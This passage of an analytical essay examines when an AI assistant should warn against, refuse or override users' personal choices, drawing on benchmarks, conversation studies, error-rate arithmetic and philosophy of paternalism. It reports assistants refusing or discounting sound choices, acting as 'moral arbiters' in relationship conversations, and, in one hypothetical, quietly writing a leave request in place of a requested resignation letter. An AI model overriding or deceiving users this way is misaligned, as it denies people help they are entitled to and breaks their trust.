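A model's confidence can also rise without new evidence. For *Reading Too Much Into It?*, Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote 604 stories in which someone's behaviour had several possible explanations. A simulated user asked eight open-weight models to explain the behaviour, then asked twice for a shorter interpretation, then asked for a clearer answer. By the end, the models expressed more certainty and interpreted events more favourably to the user. Because the last question invited a firmer answer, the researchers also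 asked it without the earlier turns. The models' answers were less certain than those they gave after the full conversation.

This matters if a developer lets an assistant press a warning only when its confidence is above some level. Suppose the woman asks four times why her brother hasn't answered her message about sharing their father's care. The assistant may become more confident that he is just busy, and therefore that she needn't resign, though she has told it nothing new. Fong and colleagues tested invented stories and didn't ask for verdicts on choices, so the effect on such a warning is an inference.

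*I Don't Know* (2026) tested a system meant to make models more careful, which answers from supplied documents and displays confidence scores. The system gave strict moral judgments less often than an ordinary one, but one version gave a judgment when a document stated a moral rule. Its caution seems to come more from keeping to the documents than from any sign that a question is hard. The test had only 30 questions, and moral choices were one of four categories.

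### HumanAgencyBench

An assistant that is unsure could ask for missing information or leave the decision to the user. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models for this in *HumanAgencyBench*. Their benchmark covers six behaviours that they think support human agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape her future willfully through action. GPT-4.1 wrote and filtered the test messages, 500 for each behaviour. OpenAI's o3 then marked each reply out of ten, deducting points for each listed fault. The scores below are average marks, not the percentage of good replies.

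| Behaviour | What the user writes | What earns marks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking clarifying questions | A request that lacks crucial information | Asking for the most important missing fact | 24.2% |
| Avoiding value manipulation | A choice between an odd personal value, such as a liking for palindromes, and an ordinary benefit, such as money | Accepting the user's value and helping with it | 42.1% |
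| Deferring important decisions | A plea for the model to make a major life decision, with reasons why it should | Leaving the decision to the user | 39.2% |

The average score for clarifying questions includes both twelve older models that scored under 10% and four of the newest at the time, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, that scored between 62% and 81%. The habit that Cheng and colleagues describe can therefore change. High scores may be easy to disrupt, though. One Claude 3.5 Sonnet model scored 66.9%, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, even a word limit.

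Anthropic's models scored highest of any developer's on deferring decisions (59.5%) and lowest on avoiding value manipulation (25.1%). A model can therefore leave a decision to the user and still argue against what she says she values. On decisions, all the models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action. The models consistently deferred in early trials, so Sturgeon and colleagues added arguments, such as the user's stress, to put them under pressure. Scores might have been higher on ordinary requests.

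Sturgeon and colleagues concede that no definition of agency will suit everyone. Some experienced users, for example, would rather get an immediate answer based on assumptions than a question. The researchers also advise developers not to treat the scores as targets. The messages are in English, come from a model and get only one reply. The odd values in the second test also limit what it can show. Sturgeon and colleagues chose them to avoid setting off safety filters and to keep out political and religious disputes, but a model that respects a liking for palindromes may not respect a daughter's sense of what she owes her father.

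The marking depends on judgment too, and the people who marked the replies differed widely about which ones supported agency. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between one person's marks and the average of the others' was only 0.32. Agreement between o3's marks and the average human mark was 0.58.

### Asking the same model again

The simplest way to correct unreliable verdicts is to ask a model several times and take the majority verdict. This works well when errors vary between attempts. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a study in which this method raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, and notes that the gain disappears when the model makes the same error on every attempt.

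Suppose 1,000 people plan to leave their jobs and all of them are choosing well. The assistant's values match those of 800 of them, but noise makes it label their choice a mistake 20% of the time. The other 200 are leaving to care for a parent. The assistant ranks careers above care, so it labels their choice a mistake 80% of the time.

| Times asked | False alarms among the 800 | False alarms among the 200 carers |
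|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 5 | 46 | 188 |
| 15 | 3 | 199 |

Voting reduces total false alarms from 320 to about 200, and almost all that remain affect the carers. It doesn't change the assistant's skew, but it leaves the carers worse off. When the assistant is asked once, 40 of them get the right verdict by chance. When it is asked 15 times, only one does.

Rewording a story changed more verdicts than rerunning it, so a developer would probably gain more by asking in several wordings and from several points of view than by repeating the same question. To test whether this helps real users, researchers would need decisions from people who had described their values in advance. They could then compare single verdicts with majority verdicts, counting false alarms separately for people with different values, because the total could fall while false alarms rise for one group, as in the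 table.

### Asking several models

Polling different models could reduce bias as well as random error, but only if the models are biased in different directions. Suppose 15 models are each wrong 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 5% of the time. If a shared value makes all 15 wrong in 20% of cases, the majority is wrong at least 20% of the time, and adding more models with the same value can't lower that minimum.

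In practice, models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more alike when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The paper treats this as a sign that the group "knows" the answer, but if the questions had four options, 15 models guessing at random would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

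Choosing a varied panel of models helps correct unreliable verdicts. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a panel of models from different families, averaging 72% accuracy, reaches the right answer. A panel averaging 81% gets the same question wrong because nearly all of its GPT models make the same error.

The type of question also affects how well agreement between models identifies correct answers. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement was the best way to pick out a correct answer on several benchmarks, and that it worked best in competition mathematics, where wrong answers rarely match. Shared errors set a much higher error floor, about 14%, on a multiple-choice test where wrong answers often coincide. Wrong answers coincide even more when the verdict is either "mistake" or "no mistake", because two models that are both wrong must give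 the same answer.

On moral questions, panels of models have so far done only slightly better than single models. Russo and colleagues' panel differed from people's judgments by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 25 for the best single models, and by about 30 points where people were most divided. Huang and colleagues also found that models from different companies have very similar priorities, so a panel would probably call the woman's choice a mistake for the same reason that one model would. Disagreement within a panel would be a more useful warning sign. A panel would be worth using if it made fewer errors than its best member on real decisions, including those of users whose values differ from the models' usual ones.

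### Training on mirrored prompts

Training can address skew by rewarding a model for treating opposite sides alike. Phan and colleagues, whose test of political rhetoric gave leading models low scores, also trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, in this way. For each political topic, they first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro then placed the small model's own reply on a scale between the two, and replies near the middle received the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a noncommittal reply received little reward even if it sounded balanced. A second set of prompts rewarded direct, substantive help.

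After training on about 1,000 prompts, the model's score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Both final scores were higher than those of any leading model in the comparison. Phan and colleagues also tried telling a model to be even-handed by adding Anthropic's published instructions to the prompt. This worked less well, because helpfulness fell by about as much as consistency rose.

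GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, and a different judge was used in training. But both judges used the same list of rhetorical techniques, and the model may have learned to avoid those particular techniques. Anthropic's separate test of even-handedness provides better evidence because its prompts are quite different. The trained model scored 98% on it, up from 82%.

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that if the left-leaning and right-leaning replies are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance. They also used mostly American topics and single replies. A larger limitation for personal advice is that they trained the model on essays and arguments about public figures and policies. A model trained this way could praise capitalism and socialism in matching terms and still tell every father who wants a pistol that he is making a mistake.

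A version for personal choices would need different pairs. In some pairs, two users would have the same facts and values but mention different politics, and the model would earn a reward for giving both the same verdict. In other pairs, only the values would differ, and the verdict should change if the right choice depends on them. Without these pairs, a model could get the full reward by ignoring what users care about. The training would have worked if, on real decisions, the gap in false alarms between liberal and conservative users shrank and misses did not increase for either group.

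### Asking users what they value

When an assistant doesn't know what a user cares about, it can ask. This would reduce errors that come from substituting the model's values for the user's.

People may find it hard to describe their values well enough. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults made 13 choices between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted each person's next 13 choices with 74% accuracy from the earlier choices and 71% from the instructions, compared with 50% for guessing. Two past choices were as useful as a person's full instructions. Instructions that an AI wrote after seeing the same lottery tasks were about as predictive as the choices, so the problem seems to be how people write instructions rather than the use of written instructions.

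About half the participants were easier to predict from their choices, a quarter were easier to predict from their instructions, and the rest showed no difference. They couldn't tell which group they were in. When they had to pick one of the two agents to act for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

These results don't carry over easily to a decision about a parent. The participants chose between lotteries, which involve money and odds, and they faced very similar choices soon afterwards. Few people have to decide more than once whether to resign to care for a father. Predicting a choice is also different from judging it. Some of the participants' choices broke standard rules of consistency, and an agent that learned from those choices would learn the inconsistencies too. Similarly, if a man has always taken jobs to please his wife, an assistant that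 infers his values from his career will approve of the next job he takes to please her.

Stated values carry the opposite risk. A user who has already decided may describe her values so that they fit the decision, and an assistant that judges the decision by those values will approve of almost anything. It might help to ask about her values before she says what she plans to do, and to ask what she would give up as well as what she cares about. Her reaction to an answer is also some evidence of what matters to her, for example if she is dismayed when the assistant suggests staying in her job. Cheng and colleagues cite research in which people's feelings about the result of a coin flip reflected what they had already wanted.

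Direct tests of this remedy have barely begun. *Socio-Normative Trustworthiness of LLM Agents* (Ghanbari Haez, 2026) outlines a doctoral project that will test reply templates with several options, signs of uncertainty and prompts for users to reflect on their goals. One pattern to watch for appeared in her earlier experiments, where models mostly recommended compromise and pressed people in weaker positions, such as employees, to give way more than people in stronger ones.

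A convincing trial would randomly assign real users to an assistant that asks about their values before judging their choices or to one that doesn't. Advisers who had interviewed each user at length could judge whether the choice served her aims, and the researchers could ask her the same question a year later. The researchers would have to count mistakes the assistant missed as well as false alarms, because an assistant that asked about values and then agreed with everyone would raise no false alarms.

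## What each kind of error costs, and whether the costs can be weighed

Two assistants can make the same number of errors and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each judges 1,000 decisions. One raises 50 false alarms and misses 5 mistakes, while the other raises 5 false alarms and misses 50 mistakes. We can't tell which is better without knowing how much harm each kind of error does.

### What a false alarm costs

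If the woman who wants to look after her father believes a mistaken warning and stays in her job, she loses time with him that she can't have later. If she delays resigning until September, she loses the summer with him. Even if she ignores the warning, the assistant has told her, after reading one message, that she is mismanaging her life, which many people would find insulting. She may also trust the assistant less and ignore a later warning that is correct, such as one about a pension deadline.

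The harms of a wrong warning affect different numbers of people. If an assistant wrongly warns 100 people and ten give up their plans, those ten lose what they had planned, but all 100 have to put up with the warning. Stronger forms of discounting a user's choice do more harm. An assistant that quietly writes a leave request for a user who asked for a resignation letter also deceives her, and she may find out only when her manager replies.

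The assistant might also convince her that sensible people put their pensions first. She would have given up some of her own values without feeling any loss, and she might even thank the assistant. False alarms are hard to discover anyway, because nobody sees how an abandoned plan would have turned out. A failed restaurant is easier to notice, so a developer who relies on complaints may hear about more misses than false alarms.

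### What a miss costs

A miss does only as much harm as an objection would have prevented, which is often less than the whole harm. Suppose the woman's neighbour loses £40,000 he invested in his cousin's restaurant. If he would have invested whatever the assistant told him, its silence cost him nothing. If a warning had a one in four chance of stopping him, the silence cost him £10,000 on average. Approval can do more damage than silence, because he may cancel an appointment with his accountant after reading that the restaurant sounds promising.

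Money can't repair every harm. A man who stops taking a blood thinner because he thinks it is a vitamin could have a stroke. Misses can also hurt people who had no say in the decision, such as the neighbour's wife, if the savings were partly hers.

### Severity, reversibility and other help

| Decision | Cost of discounting a sound choice | Cost of missing a mistaken one |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a laptop that the shop will take back | A short delay | The trouble of returning it |
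| Resigning to care for an ill father | Time with him | Years of salary and pension |
| Stopping a blood thinner | Continued side effects, perhaps serious bleeding | A stroke |
| Claiming a benefit by tomorrow, on a form the user can't read | A missed deadline | A claim for the wrong benefit and a second application |

When a decision is serious, wrongly objecting can often do as much harm as wrongly staying silent, so seriousness alone doesn't show that the assistant should object. The risk that the woman won't get her job back doesn't show it either, because she also can't get back a summer lost to waiting. Objecting is a safe default only when the delay itself does little harm.

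Both kinds of error do less harm when the user can get help elsewhere. If the man with the blood thinner sees a pharmacist on Friday, she may correct his mistake if the assistant missed it, or help him if the assistant wrongly refused. Both errors do more harm to users who have no professional to turn to, like some in Anthropic's study.

In *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026), Eunna Lee found that three models handled these costs differently. They mostly reached the same verdict on a user's choice but differed in how far they discounted it. In March 2026, Lee gave each model a scripted conversation with a distressed 30-year-old who feels that people look down on her. In different versions, she asks which luxury item would impress people, how to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and cosmetic surgery. Each model told her in over 90% of its 300 replies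 that what she wanted would not fix the underlying problem. Yet Grok 4.1 helped her pursue it or endorsed it as a source of status in 296 replies, GPT 5.4 in 274 and Claude 4.6 in none.

Lee argues that withholding help reduces users' autonomy and trust, while giving it freely strengthens their belief that a purchase or a new body will cure their distress. The experiment measured neither effect, because it had no real users. It also treats the request as a symptom of distress, whereas a real person might have a good medical reason to lose weight and need the information. Lee proposes a single sentence that offers another way of seeing the problem without contesting the user's goal. Such a sentence does little harm if the assistant has misread the user.

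### Whether people act on what a model tells them

A wrong verdict does more damage if people follow it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who discussed a personal matter reported following the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group. Giving the model personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

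People were about as likely to follow advice that a model graded as high-stakes as advice it graded as low-stakes. Even among participants with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice. Two to three weeks after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored no higher on a broad measure of well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

These figures probably overstate the model's influence because they rely on self-reports. The high rate for hobbies suggests that many participants will report following almost any suggestion, and some may already have intended to do what the model suggested. The model dates from May 2024, and a filter replaced replies that looked harmful. Most importantly for discounting, Luettgau and colleagues did not test whether people abandon a plan when a model calls it a mistake.

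People can also trust an adviser without changing what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants rated ChatGPT-5.5 as more trustworthy and convincing than human advisers, but the amounts they gave to charity did not differ significantly between the two groups. One likely reason is that the model seldom pushed participants to change their plans. It affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, and both kinds of adviser almost never challenged a plan outright. When researchers asked the model directly how to divide the £97 prize, it gave everything to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation, its suggested donations averaged £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. The experiment therefore can't show how a trusted model's objections would affect people's decisions.

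The reasons a model gives also seem to affect whether people follow its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This offers some protection against careless judgments, but less against biased ones, because an assistant that gives more weight to a user's pension than to their parents can still defend its advice with accurate figures and sound arithmetic.

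### "Who's in Charge?"

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They consider a value judgment distorted if it isn't true to the person's own values. Transcripts rarely reveal those values, so they measured the potential for distortion, which is present when users hand moral judgments over to the model. They rated it severe when a user did so systematically, for instance by trusting only Claude's ethical guidance.

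Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations had severe potential for distorted value judgments. A wider group of 7,883 conversations had moderate or severe potential, about 0.5% of the total if the researchers included every such case. Rates were much higher on personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

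The summaries of the severe cases describe Claude as a "moral arbiter". In conversations about romantic relationships, it labelled partners toxic or narcissistic, declared users' actions right or wrong, and told users to leave, without helping them work out what they wanted from a relationship. Users almost always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them. Some ended relationships based on what Claude told them.

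None of this shows that the verdicts were wrong. A woman whose husband hits her may need to hear that she should leave, and a patient who relies on a good doctor also hands over some of her judgment. In their main sample, Sharma and colleagues found no clear case of a user adopting a value judgment that wasn't her own. But they could detect one only if the user expressed it in the same conversation, and someone whose values have shifted may never notice. They did find that some users sent messages drafted by Claude and then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own. Signs that a user had acted against her own values in this way appeared in 0.018% of conversations.

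In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average when the conversation contained signs, often an expression of regret, that the user had actually acted or judged against her own values. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and people who leave ratings may be unusual. Even so, a developer who trained an assistant to earn approval could reward it for taking over users' judgments, because users often approve before they have experienced the consequences.

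### Mill's argument from error

The classic argument against interfering in people's private choices depends heavily on how often the interference would be wrong. In the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) says that adults of ordinary understanding should be free to do what affects only themselves, or affects others only with their consent. His strongest argument is that when the public interferes in such conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

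Mill's reason is that when the public judges how people should treat one another, it is at least judging its own interests. When it judges private conduct, it is deciding what is good for somebody else, and often considers only its own preferences. The participants in Cologne who imposed their own patience on strangers behaved much as Mill would have predicted. He adds that interference has to rest on general presumptions, which may be false and which outsiders are likely to misapply even when true. An assistant can make both mistakes. It may wrongly presume that a pension matters more than a parent, or it may correctly presume that people should not resign without savings but not know that the woman has inherited a house.

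This part of Mill's case depends on an error rate, so better judges could weaken it. But he also compares harms, writing that the errors a person makes against advice are "far outweighed by the evil of allowing others to constrain him". He gives no figures, but constraint could be worthwhile only if the judge were far more accurate than the public he describes, and he doesn't expect to find such a judge.

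Mill sets no such condition on advice. Other people may offer the woman reasons and encouragement, and even press them on her, as long as she makes the final decision. By his standard, she could object to the assistant holding back her email but not to it pressing a warning.

Refusal is a harder case for Mill. He allows people to avoid someone they think foolish, or to do favours for others instead, as long as they are using their own freedom and not trying to punish that person. A friend might decline to help with the letter because the subject upsets her. An assistant's refusal is harder to defend this way if it is meant to make the woman reconsider.

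Mill's argument also covers less than it first seems to. If the woman had young children who depended on her salary, their interests would give others a legitimate reason to judge her decision. Mill would then blame her for failing her children, not for managing her own life badly. When he permits insistent advice, he has in mind a society with many advisers. If one assistant presses the same priorities on millions of people, its advice starts to resemble the majority opinion he feared, even though each user can still ignore it.

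### A standard that rises with the risk

Doctors sometimes override patients, usually on the grounds that the patient isn't competent to decide. *Capacity and the competent patient*, a set of course notes on Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1990), explains that they define competence as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. It requires reasoning, communication and a reasonably stable set of values. Buchanan and Brock hold that the standard of competence should rise with the risk of the choice, so a patient might be competent to choose a cold remedy but not, with the same abilities, to refuse a life-saving operation.

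An assistant that followed this rule would ask nothing of someone buying a laptop, but it might ask the man who wants to stop his blood thinner to explain what the drug does and what could happen without it.

The riskier choice is usually the one the doctor advises against, so a patient who disagrees with the doctor faces a harder test of competence than one who agrees. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, argue that a patient who is competent to consent to a treatment must also be competent to refuse it, because both decisions require the same understanding. If doctors question a patient's competence only when he refuses, they are judging his decision rather than his competence.

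They illustrate this with a severely depressed man who refuses food and electroconvulsive therapy. He understands that he has a probably treatable illness and that he will die without food. If his mood lifted a little and he consented, his doctors would go ahead without questioning his competence. But they would overrule him if he changed his mind again as they were about to begin, although he had learned nothing new and could reason as well as before.

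The problem is worse for an assistant judging a user's ends, because how risky a choice looks can depend on the judge's values. An assistant that ranks careers above care will treat resigning as the risky option, and so demand more from the woman than from a daughter who keeps her job. If it ranked care higher, it would demand more from the daughter who keeps her job.

A defender of the rising standard can reply that consent and refusal have different consequences. Wrongly accepting a patient's consent to a safe treatment does little harm, while wrongly accepting his refusal may kill him. Alec Buchanan (2004), in *Mental capacity, legal competence and consent to treatment*, distinguishes two explanations for the rising standard. The usual one is that doctors balance the patient's autonomy against his interests. The alternative is that they want more room for error when the consequences are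 serious.

These explanations can lead to different results. Suppose a decision requires a score of 60 on some test of understanding, and the test can be off by 15 points. When a patient's life is at stake, an assessor who wants room for error would ask for 75, but only 62 if the test were accurate to within 2 points. An assessor who weighs autonomy against safety would still ask for more than 62, since a better test doesn't change what the patient stands to lose.

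Under the room-for-error explanation, an assistant with only one message to go on would need a very large margin, because it has little evidence of the user's abilities. The less evidence it had, the more the user would have to prove. But the same lack of evidence makes the assistant's own verdict less reliable, which is a reason to interfere less. A rising standard doesn't settle whether doubt about the user's abilities or doubt about the assistant's verdict should count for more.

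Culver and Gert would rather judge the decision openly. They think doctors may overrule even a competent patient's refusal if it would cause death or serious permanent injury and benefit nobody, but must accept one that is only mildly irrational. Their argument depends largely on agreement about the grave cases, which they believe almost everyone would share. No similar agreement exists about whether a daughter should give up her pension to care for her father.

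### Objections that survive a perfect judge

Several philosophers think an assistant that overrode people's choices would wrong them even if its judgments were always right. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg compares a person's authority over her own life to a nation's sovereignty over its territory. A neighbouring country doesn't gain the right to take over merely because it would govern better. Feinberg allows interference when a choice isn't truly voluntary, for example because the person is badly misinformed. He also allows brief interference to find out whether the choice is voluntary, and asks for stronger evidence that it is when the harm would be grave or irreversible.

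Seana Shiffrin argues in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that paternalism is wrong because of its motive. The paternalist replaces another person's judgment with his own, on a matter that is hers to decide, because he thinks his judgment is better. Shiffrin considers this disrespectful even if he is right about the outcome. On her account, paternalism doesn't require force, so refusing to help someone can also be paternalistic.

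Jonathan Quong takes a related view in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011). He thinks paternalism involves a negative judgment about someone's ability to run her own life, even when she has the relevant information, and that acting on this judgment treats an adult as less than an equal. Correcting a false belief need not be paternalistic under his definition. If the assistant tells the woman that her employer offers a year's unpaid leave, it gives her information without judging how she would use it.

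It is unclear whether an assistant can have a disrespectful motive, since these accounts were written about people, but its developer can. A company that instructs its assistant to resist choices the assistant judges mistaken has decided that the assistant's judgment should sometimes override its customers' judgment. Customers could object to that policy even if everyone agreed that the choices were mistaken.

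Another doubt is whether all these costs can be put on one scale. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that representing someone's well-being as a single number assumes that any part of her life can be traded against any other. They prefer to treat people as entitled to a basic minimum in each of several areas of life, with room above that minimum for their own priorities. On this view, a larger pension can't simply make up for a loss of control over one's own life. The neighbour's £10,000 is easy to calculate, but there is no obvious way to weigh it against an insult.

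### When a choice is grave and plainly uninformed

The harms from each kind of error remain even if a developer declines to weigh them. A developer whose assistant never objects has accepted every miss, including the strokes. Mill allows some interference in the chapter after his argument about error. If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may seize him, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. The interference serves the man's own aim and is needed only because he doesn't know the bridge is unsafe.

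Culver and Gert describe a similar rule for patients who don't understand a treatment decision, when the consequences fall short of death or serious injury. A representative may overrule a patient's refusal only if the patient clearly prefers what the treatment would bring and refused only because he didn't understand. If the patient's preference is unclear, the representative must accept the refusal.

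The man who thinks his blood thinner is a vitamin is in a similar position to the man on the bridge, except that the assistant has time to tell him what the drug is. He may then thank the assistant and keep taking the drug, or reply that he knows what it is for and that his doctor has told him to stop before an operation. In either case, one sentence from the assistant was enough. Stronger interference could be justified when there is no time to ask. For example, an assistant with access to someone's bank account might hold a payment for ten minutes because the recipient appears to be a fraudster.

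The positions differ once the person has the facts. Suppose an assistant tells people that resigning to care for a parent is a mistake, and is right 95% of the time by some accepted standard. Mill would let it warn them, but would probably still forbid it to hold back their resignation letters, because he thinks constraint does much more harm than error. His argument implies an accuracy threshold for constraint so high that hardly any judge would reach it.

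Buchanan and Brock would need to know how often the assistant misjudges a person's ability to make a choice. The 95% doesn't measure this, because it concerns the choice itself. Their standard of competence rises with the stakes, so the same person can be competent to make a low-stakes choice but not a high-stakes one. Whether the assistant must also be more accurate when the stakes are high depends on which kind of error its developer most wants to avoid.

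For Feinberg, even a perfectly accurate judgment that a choice is mistaken would not justify overriding it if it was informed and voluntary. Shiffrin and Quong would find overriding it equally disrespectful however accurate the judgment, though someone who accepts their accounts could still think that a grave enough harm sometimes outweighs the disrespect. Error rates matter to all three in a narrower way, because an assistant can mistake an informed choice for an uninformed one.

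## The error rates that would justify discounting a choice

Discounting choices helps users who are making a mistake and harms users who are not. Let B be the benefit of discounting a mistaken choice and C the cost of discounting a sound one, both compared with doing what the user asked. If p is the probability that a choice is a mistake, discounting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm only when:

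pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (B + C)

Discounting a choice is justified only if the probability that it is a mistake exceeds 50% when B and C are equal, or 75% when C is three times B.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published it in 1975. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues add in *The threshold model revisited* (2018) that the threshold should depend on the patient's values. Suppose a drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents a serious clot in 10% of those who have the disease. A patient who thinks the two equally bad should take it if her chance of having the disease is above 20%. If she minds a bleed twice as much as a clot, the threshold is 40%. Similarly, an assistant should need more evidence before pressing a warning on someone who hates being second-guessed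 than on someone who has asked it to challenge him.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting a risk twice. Say the neighbour's restaurant investment has a 30% chance of failing and losing him £40,000. A developer who sets p at 30% should not also reduce B to 30% of £40,000, because that would make a warning look less useful than it is.

### How often a verdict is right

An assistant's verdict has to be turned into a probability before anyone can apply the threshold. This takes the base rate r, the detection rate s (the share of mistaken choices that the assistant calls mistakes) and the false-alarm rate f (the share of sound choices that it calls mistakes). The probability that a choice is a mistake, given that the assistant says so, is:

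p = rs / (rs + (1 − r)f)

If 100 of 1,000 users are making a mistake, an assistant with a detection rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 12% objects to 70 mistaken choices and 108 sound ones. Its objections are right about 39% of the time, although it judges 86% of the 1,000 choices correctly. If discounting a sound choice does as much harm as discounting a mistaken one does good, discounting all 178 choices does more harm than good.

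Combining the two formulas gives the condition that the error rates have to meet:

s / f > ((1 − r) / r) × (C / B)

At a base rate of 10%, (1 − r)/r is 9, so the detection rate must be more than nine times the false-alarm rate when B equals C. An assistant that detects 70% of mistakes would need a false-alarm rate below about 7.8%. If C is three times B, the limit falls to about 2.6%. The table shows the highest acceptable false-alarm rate for other base rates, assuming 70% detection.

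| Base rate | C = B | C = 3B | C = 10B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 10% | 7.8% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

When rightly discounting a mistaken choice does as much good as wrongly discounting a sound one does harm (B = C), the condition holds only if the assistant's error rate is lower than the share of choices that are mistakes. An assistant that never objected would have an error rate equal to that share, because it would be wrong only about the mistaken choices. If 10% of choices are mistakes, an assistant that discounts choices must therefore be right more than 90% of the time, and more often still if C is greater than B. The flips that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found when they changed a story's point of view imply an average error rate of at least 7%. If that figure applied to personal decisions, discounting could not do more good than harm where fewer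 than 7% of choices were mistakes, unless C were less than B.

Making an assistant readier to object can make its objections less reliable. In the ELEPHANT study, GPT-4o detected 48% of the posts that the forum had condemned and had a false-alarm rate of 5%. If 10% of the choices it judged were mistaken, 52% of its objections would be right. With the prompt that asked for criticism, the rates rose to 59% and 10%, so 40% of its objections would be right at the same base rate. Both GPT-4o and the forum are poor guides to how current assistants judge personal decisions, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge.

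A developer could raise the share of objections that are correct by making the assistant object less often, but it would then detect fewer mistakes. How many it still detects depends on how well it distinguishes mistaken choices from sound ones, which d′ measures. Under the normal-curve model used earlier for sycophancy, an assistant with a d′ of 1 detects only about 10% of mistakes when its rate of objecting to mistaken choices is nine times its rate of objecting to sound ones. An assistant with a d′ of 2 detects about 73% at the same ratio.

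### When false alarms fall on one group

In a hypothetical example, an assistant judges one choice from each person in two groups of 1,000. In both groups, 10% of the choices are mistaken, and the assistant objects to 70% of those. The first group is career-minded and ranks careers and care for parents much as the assistant does, and the assistant objects to about 2% of their sound choices. The second group puts care first, and it objects to 10% of theirs. In the first group, the assistant objects to 70 mistaken choices and 18 sound ones, so about 80% of its objections are right. In the second, it objects to 70 mistaken choices and 90 sound ones, so only about 44% are right.

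If B equals C, discounting is justified for the career-minded but harmful for the family-minded. A developer who tested everyone together would count 140 correct objections and 108 wrong ones. The verdict would seem right 56% of the time, so the developer might approve a policy that leaves the family-minded worse off.

The developer could require stronger evidence before the assistant objects to the choices of users who prioritize family, but the assistant would first have to ask users what they value.

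A model's objections can be less reliable for one group than for another even when its false-alarm rate is the same for both. If a model detects 70% of mistaken choices and wrongly objects to 10% of sound ones, its objections are right 64% of the time in a group where 20% of choices are mistakes, but 44% of the time where 10% are. People in the group that makes fewer mistakes would therefore receive a larger share of unfounded objections.

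### Comments, warnings, refusals and acting otherwise

Each way of responding to a choice has its own benefit and drawback. The table gives invented points for these in the case of the woman who has asked for a resignation letter, and assumes a base rate of 10%. For comparison, it includes commenting, although adding a fact does not discount her choice.

| Response | B | C | Probability of a mistake needed | s/f needed | Probability needed to beat the next milder response |
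|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | 2 | 0.2 | 9% | 0.9 | – |
| Warning | 4 | 2 | 33% | 4.5 | 47% |
| Refusal | 5 | 15 | 75% | 27 | 93% |
| Writing a different letter | 6 | 60 | 91% | 90 | 98% |

A judge that guessed at random would have a ratio of detection rate to false-alarm rate (s/f) of 1. Even that ratio is enough to justify a comment, so the comment is worth adding whatever the verdict. The assistant that detects 70% of mistaken choices and wrongly flags 12% of sound ones has an s/f of about 5.8, which is high enough for a warning but far too low for a refusal.

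The last column matters because the assistant can choose between responses. A refusal gains only one point more than a warning if the woman is mistaken but loses 13 points more if she is not, so it is better than a warning only if the probability of a mistake is above 93%. At a probability of 39%, a warning is better than silence, but a comment is better than either. A developer who checked only whether warnings did more good than harm would not find out that a comment was better.

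Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), considers a doctor who can order a test before deciding. The doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat at once when it is above an upper one, and test in between. An assistant can similarly ask the user a question before deciding. Let B and C both be 1, and count the time and annoyance of a question as a loss of 0.05. If the answer exposes 90% of mistakes and wrongly casts doubt on 10% of sound choices, asking is best when the probability of a mistake is between 15% and 85%. This assumes that the assistant's errors in interpreting the answer are unrelated to the errors in its first verdict. An assistant that ranks careers above care might misread the woman's answer for the same reason that it misjudged her plan.

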